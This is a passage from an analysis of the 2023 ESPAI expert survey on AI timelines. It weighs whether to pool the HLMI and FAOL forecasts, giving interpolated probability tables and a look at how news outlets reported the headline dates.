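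Averaging the two published curves with equal weight roughly isolates the effect of pooling. The averaged curve reaches 20% in about 2037, 50% in about 2080, and only 65% in 2110. Pooling alone thus delays the 50% date by about 33 years, compared with 26 years in the full reanalysis. Taking medians then moves that date about seven years earlier, but it changes the ends of the curve more, moving the 20% date about a decade later and the 80% date much earlier.

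Interpolation gives the following figures for the end of 2040 and 2050. The 13.6% in the last row assumes a steady rise from zero at the time of the survey. If the curve starts slowly, the 13.6% is too high and the 8.8 points are too low.

| 2023 ESPAI answers | By 2040 | By 2050 | In the 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 36.9% | 51.4% | 14.5 points |
| FAOL, mean | 12.1% | 19.3% | 7.2 points |
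| Both pooled, mean | 24.5% | 35.4% | 10.9 points |
| Both pooled, median | at most 13.6% | 22.4% | at least 8.8 points |

Someone could apply defensible methods to this one survey and claim either that researchers see a better-than-even chance of full automation by 2050 or that they see less than a one-in-four chance. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose it for convenience, because with the median, combining years and combining probabilities give the same curve.

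### Should HLMI and FAOL be pooled?

Adamczewski argues that tasks and occupations are two wordings of the same question, and that people will remember only one headline date whatever AI Impacts does. If the survey gives two, readers can pick the one that suits them. He also points out that AI Impacts already pools respondents who were given years with respondents who were given probabilities. Anyone who objects to combining different wordings should also object to that pooling, and without it there would be no 2047 date either.

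The strongest reason not to pool the answers is that nobody knows what event the pooled date of 2073 refers to. If respondents saw HLMI and FAOL as different milestones, 2073 is the date of neither. If they saw them as the same milestone, at least one of the questions badly misled them, and averaging keeps half of the error. Pooling also hides the size of the gap between the answers, which is a useful warning about how weakly researchers are committed to their forecasts.

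The pooled estimate also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question (1,714 and 774), so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both equal weight. Counting every respondent once would raise the pooled mean for 2040 from about 25% to 29%. Equal weight is reasonable if the questions are two wordings of the same question, but someone who thinks the HLMI wording is clearer could reasonably give it more.

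His evidence that readers choose selectively is suggestive but thin. He found seven articles that reported at least one of the dates; six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If authors who report one date were equally likely to pick either, all six would pick HLMI about one time in 64. Several of these articles concern catastrophic risk from AI, which an early date makes more urgent. But HLMI also sounds more like AGI than full automation of labor does, so an author with no agenda might choose it too.

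The headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives only the HLMI date, while Portfolio reported both 2042 and 2098 from the 2024 wave and said that the result depends on the question.
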